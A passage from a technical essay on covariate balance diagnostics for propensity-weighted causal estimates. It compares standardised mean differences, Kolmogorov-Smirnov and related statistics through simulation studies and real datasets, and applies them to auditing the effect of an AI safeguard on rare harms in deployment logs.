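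Checking combinations of covariates as well can remedy this. If all the covariates are categorical and some weights balance every combination exactly, those weights remove the bias whatever the shape of m, as *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* explains. But twenty yes/no covariates have more than a million combinations, so most would be empty or nearly empty. They have only 190 pairs, and a common compromise is to check just the squares and pairwise products. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* describes one such measure, the general weighted difference, which is a weighted sum of the absolute differences in all covariates, their squares and their pairwise products.

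The KS statistic also has versions for several covariates. One of them, listed among the standard distances in *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009), compares the shares of the two groups that fall below a threshold on every covariate at once. *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (2025) states the theorem that such a statistic is a true distance, so it equals zero only when the joint distributions are identical. In the table above, the statistic would be 0.30, because 40% of treated prompts and 10% of untreated prompts are from old accounts and about other topics.

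Paik and colleagues warn that tests of this type can require a lot of computation or be weak in practice. They propose searching for the weighted sum of covariates that gives the largest KS statistic between the two groups. In this example, an unweighted sum is enough to detect the difference. If each prompt gets one point for a new account and one for a hacking question, 40% of treated prompts and 10% of untreated prompts have two points, and the KS statistic is again 0.30.

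### Three differences that pass or fail

Even with a single covariate, one of the SMD and KS checks can pass while the other fails, or both can pass while a serious bias remains. The last column gives the bias under an assumption about harm, which is explained below.

| Difference left after weighting | SMD | Variance ratio | KS | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores at the extremes | 0 | 1.8 | 0.20 | 4 points |
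| Wider spread | 0 | 2.25 | 0.097 | 1.1 points |
| Rare kind of prompt | 0.13 | Not used | 0.01 | 0.6 points |

Suppose a classifier gives each prompt a risk score of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Among untreated prompts the shares are 25%, 50% and 25%, and among treated prompts they are 45%, 10% and 45%. Both means are 0.5, so the SMD is zero even though more of the treated prompts have extreme scores. The KS statistic is 0.20, twice the usual limit, because 45% of treated prompts have the lowest score, compared with 25% of untreated ones. If the harm rate is 20 percentage points higher for scores above 0.8, the treated group's larger share of high-risk prompts (45% compared with 25%) adds 4 points of bias. With a true ATT of −4.57 points, the estimate would be −0.57, and an auditor might conclude that the safeguard has little effect.

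Entropy balancing on the mean alone would not change this difference, because the means already agree and every untreated prompt would keep the same weight. Adding the second moment would remove the difference completely, since the mean and variance together determine the shares of three known values. The variance ratio of 1.8 is a sign of the problem, but it is inside the accepted range.

**Wider spread.** Suppose the risk score is bell-shaped with a mean of zero in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 among untreated prompts and 1.5 among treated prompts. The SMD is zero and the KS statistic is about 0.097, so the groups pass both checks. The largest gap between the cumulative shares is at about 1.2 on either side of the mean. Far from the mean the gap is much smaller, but the groups differ much more in proportion. About 2.3% of treated prompts score above 3, compared with 0.13%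 of untreated prompts, a ratio of 17 to 1.

Suppose that, without the safeguard, half of the prompts above 3 lead to harm and no other prompts do. The bias is then about 1.1 percentage points. The variance ratio of 2.25 narrowly fails its check. If the treated group's standard deviation were 1.4, the variance ratio would be 1.96 and the KS statistic 0.08, so all three checks would pass even though the share of prompts above 3 would be 12 times as large in the treated group as in the untreated group.

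A column in the log marks requests for working attack code, which make up 1.1% of treated prompts and 0.1% of untreated ones. The KS statistic is 0.01, well below its limit of 0.1. The SMD is 0.13 because it divides the gap by the standard deviation, which is small for such a rare feature. If 60% of these requests lead to harm without the safeguard and no other prompts do, the bias is 0.6 percentage points.

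The SMD is only slightly above the 0.1 threshold. It would be 0.096, and pass, if the difference in means were divided by the treated group's standard deviation, as MatchIt normally does for the ATT. If the requests were ten times rarer in both groups, at 0.11% and 0.01%, the SMD would be only 0.04 even with the usual formula.

### Why these gaps matter for rare harms

Balance limits are absolute, but a safeguard against rare harms changes the harm rate by only a fraction of a percentage point. In the example with the wider spread, the harm rate without the safeguard would be 1.14% among the treated prompts and 0.07% among the untreated. If the safeguard prevents half of the harm, the logged harm rates are 0.57% with it and 0.07% without it. The safeguard then appears to multiply harm by eight when it actually halves it, even though the SMD is zero and the KS statistic is below 0.1.

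When all the harm comes from one kind of prompt, the bias as a fraction of the untreated rate of harm equals the difference in that kind's share between the two groups, divided by its share of the untreated group. If that kind makes up 0.1% of untreated prompts, keeping the bias below a tenth of the untreated rate requires a KS statistic below 0.0001, a thousandth of the usual limit.

Prompts that matter to a safeguard are often this uncommon. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, fewer than 5% of sessions included a handover to the older model. If a column marked the kinds of session likely to cause a handover, and these made up 5% of the treated group and none of the untreated group, the KS statistic for that column would be only 0.05.

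An auditor of rare harms should therefore compare shares as ratios, both for each recorded kind of dangerous prompt and for prompts above several high risk-score thresholds. These ratios are reliable only if there are enough prompts. Among 10,000 untreated prompts, a share of 0.1% is ten prompts, and chance alone would often change that count by three in either direction. Uneven weights make the ratio even less reliable.

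### Statistics that use the whole distribution

The KS statistic records one gap and ignores the rest. Two other statistics add up the gaps across the whole distribution, and Linden (2026), in *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Tests*, gives weighted versions of both:

Cramér-von Mises = Σ (F₁ − F₀)²

Anderson-Darling = Σ 2n(F₁ − F₀)² / (F(1 − F))

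Here F is the cumulative share in the two weighted groups combined, and n is their total effective sample size. The Cramér-von Mises sum has one term for each distinct value of the covariate, and the Anderson-Darling sum has one for each prompt. Both leave out the highest value, where every cumulative share is 1.

The Cramér-von Mises statistic suits many moderate gaps over a wide range of values. It squares each gap, so small gaps count for little and it does not help with rare prompts. The Anderson-Darling statistic divides each squared gap by F(1 − F), which is largest in the middle of the distribution and close to zero at the ends. In the example with the wider spread, the gap at a score of 3 is 2.1 points and the largest gap is 9.7. Taken at those two scores alone, the smaller gap counts about a twentieth as much as the larger one in the Cramér-von Mises statistic and more than half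 as much in the Anderson-Darling statistic (assuming groups of equal weight).

For a yes/no covariate, F(1 − F) is the variance of the covariate in the combined groups. The Anderson-Darling statistic therefore divides the gap by a standard deviation, almost exactly as the SMD does, and then squares the result, so both give more weight to a rare kind of prompt than the KS statistic does.

Linden compared the three statistics in simulations by adding a difference to one variable and recording how often a permutation test at the 5% level detected it. Central differences were near the quartiles, tail differences were near the 5th and 95th percentiles, and diffuse differences moved the whole distribution. Each percentage comes from 2,000 simulated datasets. Linden chose the sizes of the differences separately for the two kinds of weights, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

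| Weights and sample size | Difference | KS | Anderson-Darling | Cramér-von Mises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to treatment, 2,000 | Central | 84% | 45% | 32% |
| | Tail | 5% | 30% | 6% |
| | Diffuse | 31% | 38% | 36% |
| Estimated from treatment, 500 | Central | 64% | 78% | 66% |
| | Tail | 34% | 56% | 34% |
| | Diffuse | 54% | 67% | 64% |

When the weights were unrelated to treatment, the KS test detected the tail difference 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. With the sample doubled to 4,000, the KS test detected it 14% of the time and the Anderson-Darling test 91%. The KS test was clearly the best at detecting central differences.

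The lower half of the table is closer to an auditor's situation, where the weights have to be estimated from the log. There the Anderson-Darling test did best on all three kinds of difference. The evidence for central differences is fairly weak, because the order of the tests changed between the two designs. Linden also introduced the differences in a variable that was not in the propensity model, whereas an auditor mostly checks covariates that are in the model. The Anderson-Darling test's advantage in the tails is more dependable, because it appeared in both designs and follows from the formula.

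These figures describe how often a test detects a difference, which matters less in a log with millions of prompts, where almost any difference is detectable. The auditor needs to know whether the difference is large enough to matter. The Anderson-Darling statistic is awkward for that purpose because it quadruples if the log doubles in size and the gaps stay the same, so no fixed limit can work. It is more useful for choosing between sets of weights on the same log, but the analyst should hold n constant in the comparison, because the factor n also lowers the statistic for weights with a smaller effective sample size. A plot of the two cumulative curves then shows where the remaining gaps are.

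### Balance on predicted harm

Another approach is to estimate m and check balance on the estimate. The prognostic score is the outcome a model predicts for each prompt without the safeguard. *Covariate balance in a Bayesian propensity score analysis of beta blocker therapy*, a study of heart failure patients, credits the idea to Hansen and describes the score as summarising the covariates' contribution to the risk of the outcome.

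The analyst fits a model of harm to the untreated prompts, applies it to both groups, and compares the weighted mean predictions. If the model is correct, the difference is the bias in percentage points of harm. In the invented log before weighting, a correct model would show the full 6.68 points. Covariates unrelated to harm don't affect the check, and a rare kind of prompt counts heavily if it is very harmful.

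The prognostic score can also detect imbalance in interactions, but only if its model includes them. In the example of new accounts that ask about hacking, a model with the interaction predicts 4.6% harm among the treated and 1.9% among the untreated, which reveals the 2.7-point bias. A model that includes account age and topic only as separate terms predicts the same average for both groups, because each covariate is already balanced. The prognostic score would then pass the balance check, as the other measures do, despite the bias.

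Rare harms make the model hard to fit. The untreated group in the invented log has only 160 harmful outputs among 6,500 prompts, and a real log may have far fewer. The operator may also have seldom left the most dangerous kinds of prompt untreated, in which case the model has to extrapolate their rate of harm from other prompts.

The check needs outcomes, which the analyst was supposed to leave until last. According to MatchIt, the check uses outcomes only from the untreated group, so design and analysis remain partly separate. A developer can often keep them fully separate by fitting the outcome model to logs from before the safeguard existed, as long as the AI model and its users have not changed much since then.

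A doubly robust estimate already subtracts the difference in predicted harm. The remaining bias is the difference between the groups in the outcome model's average error. A large gap in the prognostic score therefore does not by itself bias the estimate, but it means the result depends heavily on the outcome model being right.

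## Simulation studies of which balance check tracks bias

With real data, analysts don't know the true effect of a treatment, so they can't tell whether weights that pass a balance check have also removed the bias. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true effect and can measure the bias directly. Several teams have compared balance checks this way, and they disagree. *How balance and sample size impact bias* (Markoulidakis, Holmans and colleagues, 2021) found that only the highest KS statistic among the covariates reliably indicated bias. Most other teams found that the SMD tracked bias at least as well as the KS statistic did. The teams created imbalance in different ways, which explains much of the disagreement.

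### Ten covariates and nine weighting methods

Markoulidakis and colleagues gave each simulated person ten covariates, four continuous and six yes/no. Four were confounders, three affected only the treatment, and three affected only the outcome. The log-odds of treatment depended on seven covariates, ten products of two covariates and three squares, so an ordinary logistic regression was misspecified. In the main results the outcome was continuous, and exponential terms made it strongly nonlinear in the confounders. The treatment lowered the outcome by 0.4 for everyone.

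The team generated 1,000 datasets for each scenario, at twelve sample sizes from 40 to 2,000, and weighted them with nine methods. They then estimated the ATT with a weighted regression that also included the covariates as linear terms. Relative bias is the size of the bias divided by the size of the true effect. With a true effect of −0.4, a relative bias of 0.1 means that the estimates average −0.36 or −0.44.

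| Weighting method | Sample size at which the highest KS fell below 0.1 | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Never | Large at every size |
| Covariate balancing propensity score, means only | Never | Large at every size |
| Entropy balancing, means only | Never | Large at every size |
| Covariate balancing propensity score, two or three moments | Above 1,000 | Below 0.1, even in somewhat smaller samples |
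| Entropy balancing, two or three moments | Above 1,000 | Below 0.1, even in somewhat smaller samples |
| Boosted trees, tuned on the mean SMD or the highest KS | About 2,000 | Below 0.1 from about 2,000 |

Entropy balancing on the means made the standardised mean difference (SMD) of every covariate exactly zero, but its relative bias was above 0.5, an error of more than 0.2 on an effect of 0.4. The bias remained with samples of 20,000 and 50,000. Every method that brought the highest KS statistic below 0.1 also had a relative bias below 0.1.

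### Why equal means were not enough

Markoulidakis and colleagues blame the failure on weights at or near zero. They argue that entropy balancing effectively drops some people from the analysis to equalise the means, and that leaving them out biases the estimate.

This explanation is doubtful. Correct ATT weights are also close to zero for untreated people who had almost no chance of treatment. And when entropy balancing matches variances as well as means, the weights can only become more uneven by the measure that the method minimises, because the minimisation has more constraints. If uneven weights caused the bias, the versions with two and three moments should have done worse, but they did much better.

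A leftover difference in spread fits the results better. The simulated outcome contains the term −0.2 × e^(1.3x), where x is a bell-shaped confounder. The treatment model contains the square of x with a negative coefficient, so people with extreme values of x are less likely to get the treatment. Equalising the mean of x between the treated and untreated groups does not remove the resulting difference in spread.

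Suppose that after weighting x has a mean of zero in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 among the untreated and 0.8 among the treated. The average of e^(1.3x) is then 2.33 among the untreated and 1.72 among the treated. Multiplying the difference by −0.2 gives a bias of 0.12, and the analyst would estimate an effect of −0.28 instead of −0.4. The relative bias is 0.3 even though the SMD of x is zero. Matching the variance of x would remove this bias entirely.

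The KS statistic for x in this example is 0.05 and the variance ratio is 0.64, so x passes all three usual checks. Markoulidakis and colleagues call a highest KS statistic of 0.1 "a sufficient criterion to guarantee low absolute relative bias". Here the KS statistic is about half that, yet the bias is three times what they treat as acceptable. Their limit worked in the simulations, probably because the methods that met it could also correct differences in spread.

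The comparison also has fewer independent cases than its 1,000 replicates. The main plots compare nine methods at three sample sizes. The three methods that use the covariates only as linear terms failed, while the six that can handle curves succeeded. Any statistic that responds to differences in spread might have separated the two groups equally well. The team did not test the variance ratio or the SMDs of squared covariates, which are both simple to calculate.

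### The highest value and the average

The average KS statistic over the ten covariates failed in the same way as the SMD. Entropy balancing on the means had a low average KS statistic but a large bias. The highest KS statistic therefore tracked bias partly because it takes the maximum, not only because it compares whole distributions.

The average KS statistic was so low because of the yes/no covariates. Their KS statistics are zero once the means match, so after entropy balancing at least six of the ten KS statistics were zero. The average could therefore be at most 40% of the highest value. If the highest KS statistic were 0.15, which fails the check, the average would be 0.06 or less.

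The same dilution would be worse in a deployment log with hundreds of recorded features, most of them yes/no columns such as language, country or type of account. Reporting only the average could hide a serious difference in the one risk score that matters.

The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a single irrelevant covariate can determine it. In the simulations, the covariate with the largest squared term in the treatment model had no effect on the outcome. The main comparison included all ten covariates, so the highest KS statistic may have come from a covariate that caused no bias. It would still have been a useful warning that the weighting model was too simple, but it would not have identified the source of the bias.

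### Outcomes for which balance hardly mattered

Markoulidakis and colleagues also simulated three other outcomes. One, a continuous outcome with a squared term, led to the same conclusions as the main outcome. Both outcomes contain the same exponential term in x, so the two results are not fully independent.

For the remaining two outcomes, a yes/no outcome that followed a logistic model and a continuous outcome that followed a sine curve, all nine methods performed about equally well, whatever balance they achieved. The team attributes this to the final regression, which was close to the true outcome model and removed the bias without help from the weights. There may also have been little bias to remove for the sine-curve outcome, because the relative bias stayed below 0.2 even when the analysis included only covariates unrelated to that outcome.

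Markoulidakis and colleagues present their main outcome as a worst case, and argue that analysts should plan for one because they never know the true outcome model. This is reasonable, particularly for safeguards, since harm may rise steeply at high risk scores. But because the outcome is a worst case, the results are evidence that the highest KS statistic can be a better guide than the SMD when the outcome is strongly curved, not that it usually is.

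### How the limit of 0.1 arose

Belitser, Martens and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring balance and model selection in propensity score methods*, had already described the KS statistic as one of several possible measures of balance, but Markoulidakis and colleagues wrote that there was no clear guidance on what limit to use. They proposed 0.1 because they regarded larger values as notably large, and noted that recent work used the same figure for the SMD. They then compared 0.1 with 0.2 in simulations and found 0.2 too lax. They did not look for the best value, so 0.1 is a round number that worked in one family of simulations.

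In small samples, a KS threshold of 0.1 can be too strict because chance alone produces some gap between the two groups. In a randomised experiment with 100 people in each group, the KS statistic of a continuous covariate averages about 0.12, so many fair comparisons would fail the check. This may be why some methods in the table had little bias at sample sizes where their highest KS statistic was still above 0.1. In a log with a million prompts in each group, the chance level is about 0.001, so a KS statistic of 0.09 would pass the check despite reflecting a real difference between the groups.

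Chance also affects the team's advice on sample size. They recommend 60 to 80 observations per confounder in each group, or 840 to 1,120 in total for seven confounders, which is roughly the size at which the highest KS statistic fell below 0.1. Methods that balanced two or three moments needed only 45 to 60 observations per confounder to bring the relative bias below 0.1. The team still recommends the larger number because, with real data, an analyst can check the balance but not the bias.

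With 20 covariates, the rule requires 1,200 to 1,600 prompts in each group, which the invented log easily meets. But 100 of the 160 harmful outputs in the untreated group come from 500 risky prompts, so the estimate depends mostly on a small part of the log. The simulations behind the rule used a continuous outcome that varied for everyone, so they give little guidance on how many prompts an auditor needs when harm is rare.

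### Good balance on the wrong covariates

Markoulidakis and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven different sets of covariates. With the main outcome, whenever a set left out some of the four true confounders, the bias was large for every weighting method and sample size, even if the set looked well balanced. An analyst who balanced only the three covariates that affect treatment could get an acceptable KS statistic but a very large bias. The same could happen to an auditor whose log had no measure of risk.

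Among the covariate sets that contained all four confounders, adding covariates that affect only the outcome made the estimates more precise. Adding covariates that affect only the treatment increased both bias and error. The team therefore suggests asking subject experts which covariates matter, and using correlations with the treatment and the outcome as supporting evidence.

### Studies in which the standardised mean difference did as well or better

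In a 2014 comparison, Franklin and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. They used matching, which pairs treated people with untreated people who have similar propensity scores. They varied the balance by gradually reducing the largest score difference allowed within a pair.

Adenyo, Guertin and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation and comparison of covariate balance metrics in studies with time-dependent confounding* that the SMD, the general weighted difference and the C-statistic had the strongest association with bias. The KS statistic was among the measures with a weaker association. The analyst calculates the C-statistic by training a new model to distinguish treated from untreated people in the matched sample. A value of 0.5 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

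The general weighted difference performed well, which is partly consistent with the results of Markoulidakis and colleagues. This measure includes the squares and pairwise products of the covariates, so it responds to differences in spread and to some interactions. Franklin's results are evidence against using the KS statistic to summarise balance, but not against checking more than the covariate means.

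Two studies of drug safety found little difference between the SMD and the KS statistic. Groenwold and colleagues examined whether long-acting beta-agonists, a type of inhaled medicine, were related to heart attacks. In their real data, the two statistics had a correlation of 0.92. In their simulations, bias had a correlation of 0.55 with the SMD and 0.52 with the KS statistic. They recommend using either.

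Ali, Groenwold and colleagues (2014), in *Propensity score balance measures in pharmacoepidemiology*, simulated rare outcomes with yes/no and mixed covariates, because earlier simulations had used only bell-shaped covariates. With at least 1,000 people, every measure's rank correlation with bias was between 0.50 and 0.68, however common the outcome was. In smaller samples with mixed covariates, the correlation was 0.51 for the SMD and between 0.11 and 0.43 for the other measures, including the KS statistic. They recommended the SMD. The KS statistic tends to be high by chance in small samples, which may account for part of this gap.

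These results offer only limited reassurance about rare harms. A rare outcome can still depend smoothly on common covariates, as heart attack risk does on age. A check that correlates with bias on average may still miss a small surplus of a rare but very harmful kind of prompt.

Stuart, Lee and Leacy (2013), in *Prognostic score-based balance measures can be a useful diagnostic*, tested three ways of using the propensity score: ATT weights, matching, and sorting people into bands with similar scores. The SMD of the prognostic score had the highest correlations with bias overall, and the average SMD of the covariates also had a high correlation. The good results for mean-based measures therefore come from studies of weighting as well as matching.

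Stuart and colleagues report that errors in the model generally did not harm the prognostic score's performance. Such errors would matter more in the simulations of Markoulidakis and colleagues, where entropy balancing on the means would give both groups the same average linear prognostic score. The check would then pass despite a relative bias above 0.5.

### When the two statistics move together

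The most detailed comparison under weighting comes from Adenyo and colleagues, who simulated a treatment at two points in time, with six covariates at each. For every dataset, they calculated balance and bias without weights and with five sets of weights. Some sets adjusted for only one time point, and others capped the largest weights. They averaged the SMD and the KS statistic over the covariates, then measured how much of the variation in bias each balance measure explained, on a scale from 0 to 1.

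| Simulated scenario | Average SMD | Average KS | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, 10,000 people | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Base case, 1,000 people | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Nonlinear outcome | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Nonlinear outcome and treatment | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Covariates with no effect on the outcome | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The SMD and the KS statistic predicted bias almost equally well, even when the outcome was nonlinear. In the base case, the average KS statistic was between 0.4 and 0.5 times the average SMD wherever there was a noticeable imbalance. For example, without weights, the average KS statistic at the first time point was 0.14 and the average SMD was 0.32. A simple shift of a bell-shaped covariate gives almost the same ratio, about 0.4. The two statistics therefore carried nearly the same information.

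This happened because the sets of weights differed mainly in whether they adjusted for a whole time point. Omitting a time point leaves its means unequal, which affects both statistics. In the study by Markoulidakis and colleagues, entropy balancing forced the means to be equal but left the spreads different, and none of Adenyo's weights did this. Franklin's matching probably had a similar effect to Adenyo's weights, since allowing only closer pairs tends to reduce differences in means and in spread together.

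A high correlation with bias also doesn't guarantee that a check will help an auditor, because much of the correlation in these simulations comes from datasets with obvious imbalance, which any check would reject. An auditor normally has weights that already pass the SMD check and needs to know whether bias remains. If the weighting method sets every SMD to zero, the SMDs provide no information about remaining bias, but the KS statistic, the variance ratio and the SMDs of squared covariates still do.

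The C-statistic was one of the three best measures in Franklin's study of matching, but clearly the worst in most of Adenyo's weighting scenarios. In one comparison, capped weights reduced the average SMD at the first time point from 0.32 to 0.11, but the C-statistic, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, stayed at 0.54. Results from matching, including Franklin's for the KS statistic, may therefore be a poor guide to how a check behaves under weighting.

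Adenyo and colleagues prefer the Mahalanobis balance, which combines the differences in all the covariate means and allows for correlations between covariates. It explained 93% of the variation in bias in the base case, no more than the SMD did, but they prefer it because the bias it predicted at perfect balance was closest to zero. However, it compares only means, so it would also have been zero for entropy balancing on the means.

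In the last scenario in the table, the imbalance was large but caused no confounding, and no balance measure usefully predicted the small remaining errors.

### Balance checks as tuning rules

Analysts use balance statistics to choose weights as well as to check them. Griffin and colleagues simulated teenagers in drug treatment to compare tuning for balance with tuning for prediction, and tried four balance rules for choosing the number of boosted trees. No rule was best in every setting. The differences between rules were usually tiny, but not in the hardest case, which compared abstainers with drug users. The table gives the typical error of the estimated ATE, in standard deviations of the outcome, when the model also contained 86 irrelevant covariates.

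| Statistic minimised | Trees tuned for ATE balance | Trees tuned for ATT balance |
|---|---|---|
| Average SMD | 0.296 | 0.719 |
| Highest SMD | 0.305 | 0.636 |
| Average KS | 0.299 | 0.662 |
| Highest KS | 0.291 | 0.390 |

The choice of statistic hardly mattered when the analyst tuned for the correct target. But when the analyst tuned for ATT balance and estimated the ATE, the highest KS statistic was much better than the other three. This advantage came from combining the maximum with the comparison of whole distributions, since neither the highest SMD nor the average KS statistic had it.

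That result from a separate simulation gives some support to Markoulidakis and colleagues, but only where the analyst had made an avoidable mistake. In the same hard case with 90 relevant covariates, using the highest KS statistic gave a slightly larger error in estimating the ATT (0.126) than using the average SMD (0.119).

Boosted trees do not force the means to match exactly. As the model grows, differences in means and in the rest of the distribution tend to shrink together, so the four rules often lead to similar estimates.

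### Bias from spread alone

Linden (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, studied differences in variance. In the main simulation, the covariate had the same mean in every group by construction. The outcome depended on the covariate's square, but the regression included only a straight-line term. Any systematic bias therefore came from differences in variance, which the SMD could not detect. Linden compared three, four or six treatment groups and summarised the variance ratios between them in three ways.

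With three groups, the main summary's correlation with bias was 0.81 in samples of 200 and 0.99 in samples of 10,000. A strong relationship was almost inevitable because Linden designed the simulation so that variance would cause the bias. The finding about how large a difference must be to matter is more useful.

The usual rule for variance ratios comes from simulations by Cochran and Rubin in 1973, in which regression adjustment became unreliable once the ratio reached 2 or fell to 1/2. Linden used a stricter standard, counting a dataset as biased if the average error exceeded 0.1 standard deviations. The rule flagged only 46% of the biased datasets when applied to the largest ratio between any two groups, and 9% when applied to the geometric mean of the ratios.

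Linden also estimated how large a difference in variance made a bias above 0.1 standard deviations more likely than not. This threshold depended on how variance affected the outcome and on the shape of the covariate's distribution. For two groups of equal size, it would be a variance ratio between about 1.24 and 1.37 in three of the designs, and about 1.8 in a fourth with a skewed covariate. These ratios are approximate conversions, because Linden simulated at least three groups.

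Linden did not test the KS statistic in these simulations. As a rough comparison, two bell-shaped distributions with equal means and a variance ratio between 1.24 and 1.37 have a KS statistic of about 0.03 to 0.04, well below the usual limit of 0.1. The usual variance and KS limits are therefore both too loose if an auditor has reason to think that harm is concentrated at extreme risk scores.

Even Linden's stricter standard is too loose for rare harms. In the invented log, 4.8% of outputs are harmful without the safeguard, so the standard deviation of the yes/no outcome is about 21 percentage points. A tenth of that is 2.1 points, nearly as large as the safeguard's true ATE of 2.4 points.

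## Real datasets on which both checks were run

Real datasets can show what kind of imbalance the SMD and the KS statistic each miss in practice, and whether fixing it changes the estimated effect. They can't show which check is right when the two disagree, because the true effect is unknown. In a study of heart-failure patients, the KS statistic contained information that the SMD lacked. In a study of teenagers in drug treatment, only the SMD exceeded its limit.

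### A programme for heart-failure patients

Linden analysed a health plan's programme for people with congestive heart failure, in which nurses telephoned patients or monitored them remotely to keep them out of hospital. Of the 5,907 patients, 766 took part. Linden used a logistic regression on 12 covariates to calculate weights for estimating the ATE, and examined balance on two of them: a score that predicts a patient's health costs from past prescriptions, and the Charlson index, which measures how many other serious illnesses a patient has. Linden then added the squares of both to the regression and calculated new weights.

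| Covariate | Check | No weights | First weights | With squared terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost score | SMD | 0.191 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| | Variance ratio | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| | KS | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.038 |
| | KS p-value | below .001 | .007 | .300 |
| Charlson index | SMD | 0.211 | 0.034 | 0.039 |
| | Variance ratio | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| | KS | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.033 |
| | KS p-value | below .001 | .002 | .170 |

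The first weights met all the usual limits. But permutation tests, which compare the real groups with randomly relabelled ones, still found differences on both covariates. The p-values were between .002 and .009 for the KS, Anderson-Darling and Cramér-von Mises statistics.

Adding the squared terms cut the KS statistics almost in half but barely changed the SMDs, which averaged 0.040 under both sets of weights. An analyst who looked only at SMDs would therefore have had no reason to prefer the second set. The first set had already met the KS limit of 0.1, so checking only against that limit would have given no reason to look for another.

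The variance ratio was also a sign of the problem, because it was closer to 1 before weighting than after the first weights, which made the means more alike but the spreads less alike. Under the first weights, the covariates had KS statistics of 0.071 and 0.058. Two bell-shaped distributions with the same SMD and variance ratio as either covariate would have a KS statistic of only about 0.04, so the rest came from other differences in shape or from chance. In a randomised experiment with groups of this size, the KS statistic of a continuous covariate averages about 0.034, so the second weights left little to improve.

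The better balance hardly changed the result. Hospital admissions fell in both groups, but less among participants. The difference was 0.112 admissions per patient with the first weights (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.215) and 0.124 with the second weights (0.023 to 0.224). Without weights, the difference was 0.060, and the interval included zero. Linden cautions that a stable estimate does not show that the leftover imbalance was unimportant in general.

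Assume the programme had the same effect on everyone. By the bound V × KS, a KS statistic of 0.071 on the cost score could then produce a bias of 0.112 by itself only if the expected change in admissions varied by at least 1.6 across the range of the score. That is a lot, given that the average fall among non-participants was only about a third of an admission per patient.

Both estimates could still be far from the truth. Taken literally, they mean that a programme designed to prevent admissions increased them. Patients may instead have enrolled because their health was getting worse in ways the records did not capture, and even perfect balance on the cost score would not correct for that. Linden chose the two covariates to illustrate the problem, so the example does not show how often it occurs.

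### When only the standardised mean difference failed

The two checks disagreed in the opposite direction on the adolescent drug-treatment data from the tutorial by Markoulidakis and colleagues. The table compares nine sets of weights.

| Weights | Highest SMD | Highest KS | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.16 | 10,152 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.05 | 6,062 |
| Boosted trees, tuned on the mean SMD | 0.07 | 0.03 | 7,752 |
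| Boosted trees, tuned on the highest KS | 0.07 | 0.03 | 7,877 |
| Covariate balancing propensity score, means | 0.02 | 0.06 | 7,534 |
| Same, two moments | 0.05 | 0.05 | 7,564 |
| Same, three moments | 0.06 | 0.04 | 7,711 |
| Entropy balancing, means | 0 | 0.05 | 8,071 |
| Same, two moments | 0 | 0.04 | 7,838 |
| Same, three moments | 0 | 0.03 | 7,743 |

Logistic regression failed the SMD check at 0.13 and easily passed the KS check at 0.05. Both values may come from the same gap, because a bell-shaped covariate that shifts by 0.13 standard deviations has a KS statistic of 0.05. But Markoulidakis and colleagues report only the highest value of each statistic, and the two could belong to different covariates.

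The two checks also rank the weights differently. Entropy balancing on the means was perfect on the highest SMD and logistic regression was the worst method, but the two tied on the highest KS statistic. An auditor who replaced the SMD with the KS statistic and kept the limit of 0.1 would have accepted the logistic weights.

Markoulidakis and colleagues wanted a low KS statistic and a large effective sample size, so they chose the boosted trees tuned to minimise the highest KS. With those weights, teenagers in one programme stayed abstinent for 1.3 more days out of 90 than those in the other (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 2.56). They did not estimate the effect with the logistic weights, so it is unclear whether the failed SMD check mattered. They also found that an unmeasured confounder no stronger than the recorded ones could easily erase the result.

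### An extreme disagreement that is probably an error

A third example looks like the strongest case for using the KS statistic. Linden weighted 4,642 births to compare mothers who smoked with those who did not. After weighting, the mothers' ages had an SMD of 0.041 and a variance ratio of 1.08, but a KS statistic of 0.304, three times the limit.

These figures are hard to reconcile. The difference between two means equals the signed area between their cumulative curves, so areas on opposite sides of a crossing offset each other. Given the reported KS and Cramér-von Mises statistics, and ages in whole years, the total area ignoring sign must be at least 2.8 years. An SMD of 0.041 corresponds to a difference in means of only about a quarter of a year. Both can be true only if the curves cross and the areas nearly cancel, but Linden describes curves that stay apart through the middle of the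 age range and then converge. One of the figures may come from the wrong weights. The example should not count as evidence until someone has recalculated the figures.

### Permutation tests when the weights are estimated

In a permutation test, the analyst shuffles the treatment labels many times and recalculates the balance statistic after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the statistic is at least as large as the real one:

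p = (1 + number of shuffles at or above the real value) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Shuffling the treatment labels works well when the weights don't depend on them, but propensity weights do. Linden simulated three ways to handle this dependence in samples of 500 and recorded how often each gave a false alarm at the 5% level.

| Method | Propensity model | KS | Anderson-Darling |
|---|---|---|---|
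| Keep the original weights | Right | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Re-estimate the weights after each shuffle | Right | 12.1% | 8.2% |
| Draw new treatments from the propensity scores | Right | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Draw new treatments from the propensity scores | Wrong | 22.1% | 15.2% |

If each person keeps their original weight in every shuffle, the test gives too few false alarms, probably because the weights were fitted to make the real groups match, not the shuffled ones. Linden used this method for the heart-failure patients, so the low p-values under the first weights are stronger evidence of imbalance than they appear, and the high p-values under the second weights are weaker evidence of balance.

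Re-estimating the weights after each shuffle gives too many false alarms, although it seems more faithful to the original analysis. Shuffling destroys the relationship between treatment and the covariates, so the new weights are nearly equal. In the simulation, their effective sample size was 99% of the full sample, compared with 77% for the real weights. The shuffled statistics were therefore less noisy than the real one, which looked unusually large by comparison. When treatment was more strongly related to the covariates and the propensity model was wrong, the false alarm rate reached 46%.

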